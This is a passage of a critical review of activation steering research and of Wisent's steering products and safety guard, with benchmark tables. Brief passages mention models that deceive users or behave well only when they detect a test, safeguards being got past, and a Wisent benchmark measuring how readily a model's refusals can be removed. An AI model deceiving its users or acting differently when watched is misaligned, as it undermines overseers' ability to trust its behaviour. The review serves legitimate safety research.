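Newer benchmarks show where prompting has the advantage. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sets goals at three levels of detail. A broad goal might be to sound enthusiastic, a more specific one to use celebratory emphasis, and an exact one to include the word "hooray". The table gives average scores out of 4 for Gemma-2-9B, combining concept, instruction-following and fluency as AxBench does.

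| Method | Broad goal | Specific manner | Exact wording | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 | 0.81 |
| Averaged-difference vector | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 | 1.98 |
| RePS, a trained vector | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 | 2.56 |
| Prompting | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 | 3.10 |

The simple vector did as well as prompting on broad goals but had almost no effect on exact wording. This partly supports the survey's optimism, because honesty and harmlessness are broad goals, and AxBench's narrow topics may be a hard case for steering. Still, neither benchmark shows that steering is clearly stronger than prompting.

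Side effects are a further obstacle. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods on two Gemma-2 models, measuring how strongly each expressed a target concept and how it affected language quality, general ability and safety. No activation steering method expressed the concept more strongly than their main prompting baseline without doing more damage elsewhere. Steering's one practical advantage was its adjustable strength, which lets users who accept the damage push further than a prompt allows.

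Steering methods are improving. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) found that a prompt, unlike popular steering methods, acts strongly on some parts of a text and hardly at all on others. The steering models they trained to imitate this pattern compared favourably with prompting on AxBench. When Yang and colleagues tested one version on the larger Gemma model, it raised the concept score by 1.30 points on a two-point scale, but still had more side effects than prompting.

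The low score for sparse autoencoders also seems partly due to poor feature selection. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) chose and labelled the features with a supervised method and came close to LoRA's performance on AxBench.

All three benchmarks used models with no more than about nine billion weights, so they don't show how steering compares on the far larger models that companies now deploy. The models they used also generally try to follow their prompts. Wehner and colleagues argue that steering could matter most for a model that is trying to deceive its users, since telling it to be honest may achieve nothing. But the usual way of finding an honesty vector could also fail on such a model. If researchers build the contrastive pairs by instructing it to be honest or to lie, its activations might encode only what the human wants to hear.

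## Bartoszcze's research proposals and the Wisent software

Bartoszcze wrote one online post to accompany the 2025 survey and another soon after. Both make a bolder case for representation engineering than the survey does. In the later post, he claims that neither AI safety nor AI capabilities will progress meaningfully until researchers understand models' internal representations, and he proposes two research projects. His company, Wisent, builds software based on representation engineering techniques.

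### The case for studying representations

Bartoszcze's main reason is that the usual safeguards check only a model's inputs and outputs. Benchmarks and filters may miss a model that has turned against its users, and attackers get past the safeguards of leading models within hours. Fine-tuning changes a model's internals, but developers don't monitor the changes, and repeating it for every user would cost too much. He also doubts that industry will agree to slow AI development, so he wants researchers to get better at diagnosing and editing models while it continues.

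Bartoszcze compares a language model to a car. A mechanic can replace a radiator without knowing about every atom in the engine, and researchers might fix a model without explaining all of it. For the same reason, he prefers representation engineering to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model from its smallest working parts. The comparison supports the idea that partial understanding can be useful, but it fits less well with the claim that understanding must come before progress, since people also improve machines by trial and error.

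The claim about capabilities looks weak now, because language models have improved greatly since early 2025 even though researchers still understand only part of what happens inside them. The claim about safety is harder to dismiss, because a model that behaves well in tests may do so only when it detects that it is being tested.

The strongest counterargument concerns control and comes from *State of Interpretability & Ideas for Scaling Up*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI that does not address Bartoszcze directly. The speaker says that anyone who wants a model to sound angry or speak French can simply ask it to. Software can also write the prompts automatically. The speaker doubts that steering will soon replace prompting or fine-tuning as the sensible way to get a chosen behaviour. The AxBench results support this view, but it does not weaken Bartoszcze's argument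 for monitoring, because asking a model whether it is deceiving people is not a reliable check.

### Universal representations

Bartoszcze suspects that a vector built from truthful and untruthful answers captures something narrower than truthfulness in general, such as truthfulness in English on one kind of question. Researchers who build such vectors often say that they have found the model's representation of truthfulness. A *universal representation* would keep its effect across benchmarks and languages, including a cipher invented for the test. Bartoszcze also wants a theory for measuring how far a vector from a particular sample is from the universal concept.

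Bartoszcze suggests a simple experiment with TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Researchers would build a vector from some of the questions and check that it improves answers to the rest. They would then apply the vector to a Spanish version of the benchmark. If it helped less, he would conclude that the vector captured something specific to English and to that sample.

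A smaller gain in Spanish would show that the vector's effect does not carry over fully. It would not show that the model has separate English and Spanish concepts of truth, because there are several other possible explanations:

- The model may know fewer of the answers in Spanish, and a vector cannot bring out knowledge that the model lacks.
- A layer and strength that work well in English may be wrong for Spanish.
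- A misconception that is common among English speakers may be less tempting in translation, which would leave fewer mistakes to correct.
- The difference may be chance. With 400 test questions and accuracy near 50%, each score has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, so gains of ten points in English and six in Spanish would be weak evidence of a real difference.

A second vector, built from Spanish examples, would make the experiment more informative. If it worked much better in Spanish than the English vector did, the English vector probably missed something. If both had equally little effect, the problem would more likely be the model's Spanish or the steering method.

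Equal gains in both languages would not be conclusive either. TruthfulQA counts noncommittal answers as truthful, so a vector that only made the model cautious could raise both scores. Bartoszcze's requirement that the effect also hold on other benchmarks helps if some of them penalise a model for not answering.

There is some evidence that a general representation of truth exists. In another FAR.AI talk, *Improving AI Safety with Top-Down Interpretability*, the speaker reports that models answer TruthfulQA badly even though their activations reveal the right answers with high accuracy, and concludes that models have a consistent internal concept of truth. But, as in AxBench, a direction that is good for detecting a concept can be poor for steering. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats steering as the stronger test because, if pushing along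 a direction consistently changes a behaviour, this is evidence that the representation helps cause it. By that standard, Bartoszcze's experiment would test whether the same representation affects answers in both languages.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes a trade-off between steering methods that could make a universal vector hard to find. Researchers can estimate a single fixed vector from few examples, but the change the model needs may be more complicated, so the vector can miss part of the concept. A more flexible method could represent that change, but it would be harder to estimate because activations often contain more than a thousand numbers, and it could pick up chance patterns in the sample.

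*ASA* (2026) suggests a compromise. It steers agents that call software tools by combining directions shared across several subject areas with adjustments for each area. If concepts generally work this way, a single universal vector would capture only the shared part. *ASA* also warns that later stages of a model's computation can weaken a vector's effect. A vector could therefore capture the right concept and still fail to change the output.

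### Choosing an intervention for each query

Bartoszcze's second proposal responds to steering's side effects. A vector that improves truthfulness may make long answers less fluent, and a user who wants a poem may get no benefit in return. Bartoszcze proposes choosing the intervention separately for each query:

1. The model reads the query and selects useful representations from a tested list, or generates new ones. A tricky factual question might call for truthfulness, and a programming question for good Python code.
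2. The model attempts an answer while the system records its activations.
3. The system checks whether the activations are close enough to the wanted representations and far enough from unwanted ones, such as harmfulness.
4. If they are not, the system shifts the activations in the right direction.

Bartoszcze expects this to take a lot of computing, and suggests storing the most useful vectors with their best settings.

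A made-up example shows how selective steering could help. Suppose a model would answer 100 of 1,000 queries falsely, and steering corrects 20% of those answers but spoils 5% of the other 900. Steering every query corrects 20 answers and spoils 45, a net loss of 25. Now suppose a detector finds 80 of the 100 problem queries and wrongly flags 180 others. Steering only the flagged queries corrects 16 answers and spoils 9, a net gain of 7. Selective steering produces a gain only if the detector is accurate enough.

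Bartoszcze wrote that he had not seen the two ideas done before, though he acknowledged work on universal representations defined differently. For the second proposal, this can be true only of the full system. *ASA* credits two 2024 papers, by Lee and colleagues and by Rahn and colleagues, with conditional methods that make steering more precise. IBM's software library *Activation Steering* uses *condition vectors* to decide from the input whether to steer, and can combine several conditions with logical rules. Bartoszcze and colleagues included such methods in their own survey. The proposal may be the first to combine choosing among many concepts, creating new ones when needed, and checking an attempted answer before intervening.

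Later results support the simpler form of the idea. *Persona-Vector Routing* measures how strongly a prompt's final activations point along a hallucination vector, and a small classifier uses this to estimate the risk of a false answer. The system answers low-risk prompts normally and steers the model only on high-risk ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 38.6% to 51.2%, a substantial gain that cut wrong answers by about a fifth. However, the system handles only one concept and decides whether to steer before the model starts writing, so it does not test Bartoszcze's plan to select from a large collection of representations and check the answer as the model writes it.

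*ASA* applies a similar principle to tool use, where an agent must produce a command in an exact format or the software cannot run it. It steers only with enough confidence that a tool call is appropriate. Steering selectively matters even more here because a wrong intervention can break the whole task.

### Wisent's founding and chat product

Wisent's founding date is unconfirmed, but the company existed by February 2025, when Bartoszcze listed it on the survey. The job advertisement *Founding ML Engineer* gave its legal name as Wisent-AI, Inc. The advertisement offered remote work from Poland at $3,000 to $8,000 a month and described three product lines: open-source safeguards, a chatbot that consumers can edit, and diagnostic tools for businesses. It also mentioned custom work for unnamed existing clients.

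Bartoszcze introduced the chatbot on the *Wisent* page of Product Hunt, a site where makers announce new software, and described himself as a solo founder trying to ship it in record time. Users could build a persona by combining characteristics, each with its own steering vector, and then chat with it or connect it to their own software. Bartoszcze compared the product to Golden Gate Claude, a demonstration in which Anthropic altered its model's activations so that it kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge.

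The launch text contained no test results to support its promise of "complete and simple" control of a model, including the ability to make it "hallucination-free". Adjustable personalities are a plausible use of steering because they are broad goals, though they depend on combining vectors, which can interfere with one another according to the survey. The promise about hallucinations is much harder to believe. Bartoszcze makes the same promise in his first online post, but he also lists damage to other abilities, arbitrary settings and unreliable evaluation as unsolved problems.

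### The open-source guard

Wisent's main open-source package began as wisent-guard, which monitors a model and blocks unwanted answers. In August 2025, SourcePulse listed the wisent-guard code repository as four months old. An early release credited a "team of 1", meaning Bartoszcze, and Wisent later described a team that he led.

The guard starts from contrastive pairs of good and bad answers. A refusal and a harmful reply differ in almost every word, so it is unclear where to compare their activations. The package therefore puts both answers into a multiple-choice question and makes two copies, one ending in "A" and the other in "B". It reads the activations at that letter, which is the only difference between the copies. If the good answer is always option A, as in Wisent's example, the guard may learn to distinguish the letters instead of good and bad answers. Shuffling the options would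 prevent this.

The package offers two ways to use these activations. One averages them into a vector v and measures how closely new activations a point in the same direction, using the cosine similarity a·v / (|a||v|). A value of 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The other, which Wisent recommends, trains a classifier on the activations. If the score passes a chosen threshold while the model is writing, the guard blocks the answer rather than steering the model towards a better one.

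The classifier is a standard tool. *On Scott Alexander's description of Representation Engineering*, an earlier critique of claims about the field, argues that an ordinary linear classifier probably reads activations about as well as the specialised method that representation engineers introduced. Wisent therefore mainly makes the technique easier for developers to use.

Wisent advertised a 43% reduction in hallucinations for Llama 3.1 8B on TruthfulQA and wrote that the approach "outperforms every possible alternative". The figure comes from a test in which the guard caught 12 of 28 hallucinations that its classifier had not seen in training. The guard also wrongly flagged five other answers, so about 29% of its flags were false. With only 28 hallucinations, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from roughly 27% to 61%.

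The word "reduction" also overstates the result, because blocking a false answer hides it from the user but does not supply a true one. Wisent acknowledges that false alarms reduce the benefit, and puts the net gain at seven answers. Its only numerical comparison is with a reduction of about 6% that another team reported on a different task, answering medical questions. Wisent describes these hallucinations as "out of distribution", but testing on new questions from the same benchmark would not meet Bartoszcze's own standard for a universal representation.

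Wisent gave the raw counts, published the evaluation code and called the guard experimental. It also recommended checking the results by hand because an AI grader performed poorly. The later package description omits the 43% figure and gives no new result in its place.

### Two modified models

Wisent also released a version of Llama 3.1 8B with the guard built in. Wisent claims that it detects more than 90% of harmful content with fewer than 5% false positives, but does not name the test data. Even if these figures are right, the guard could block many harmless answers. If 100 of 10,000 answers were harmful, a guard with 90% detection and 5% false positives would block 90 harmful answers and 495 harmless ones. Wisent estimates that the guard makes the model 10–20% slower. If the guard fails to start, the model displays a warning and runs without any screening, which is a poor default for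 a safety product.

The second model uses steering instead of blocking. It adds a vector of 3,584 numbers to Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a coding model, to improve its programming. The Wisent file containing the vector is only about seven kilobytes. Wisent searched layers 15 to 28 and strengths from 0.1 to 5, and chose layer 24 and a strength of 0.9.

In one version of the model's documentation, Wisent reports 64% accuracy on a validation set from MBPP Plus, a benchmark of short Python problems. It gives no score for the unsteered model and writes that measuring any improvement would require a test on all 378 problems. In another version, Wisent reports 52.1% on the full set as the best result of its search. If the search used the same problems, this score will tend to overstate performance on new ones. Without the unsteered model's score under the same conditions, neither figure shows that the vector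 helped.

Jan Piotrowski's *cv* gives a more sober account of this work. Piotrowski, who uploaded the coding vector, worked at Wisent in July and August 2025, building a system for repeatable steering experiments and releasing two steered models. Piotrowski reports that "syntax-level fixes did not translate into reasoning gains", meaning that steering could tidy up the form of the model's output without making it better at solving problems. This is a brief remark, not a full evaluation, but it fits the wider evidence that steering changes style more easily than ability.

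### Projects in 2026

By 2026, Wisent's work extended well beyond the original guard. Bartoszcze's account on PyPI, the main public library of Python software, lists 12 packages. Several support a larger one, wisent, which Wisent describes as a free framework that uses activations to detect harmful or false outputs. One of these supporting packages searches automatically for good steering settings, and others run benchmarks or score the results. The search tool makes trial and error easier but does not provide the theory that the survey called for.

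The newer projects also involve autonomous agents. Bartoszcze has published singularity-ai, a framework for building them, and Wisent hosts a game theory environment for training and testing agents on strategic decisions. A dashboard tracks the finances and activity of an "AI agent economy". Wisent credits the dashboard to an AI agent called Adam and credits a set of small developer tools to another called Eve. The company also publishes a benchmark that measures how effectively people can remove a model's refusals.

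The agent projects have no obvious connection to Bartoszcze's two research proposals, which concern universal representations and a system that chooses interventions for each query. The package descriptions mention neither idea, so they don't show how far he has developed either one.
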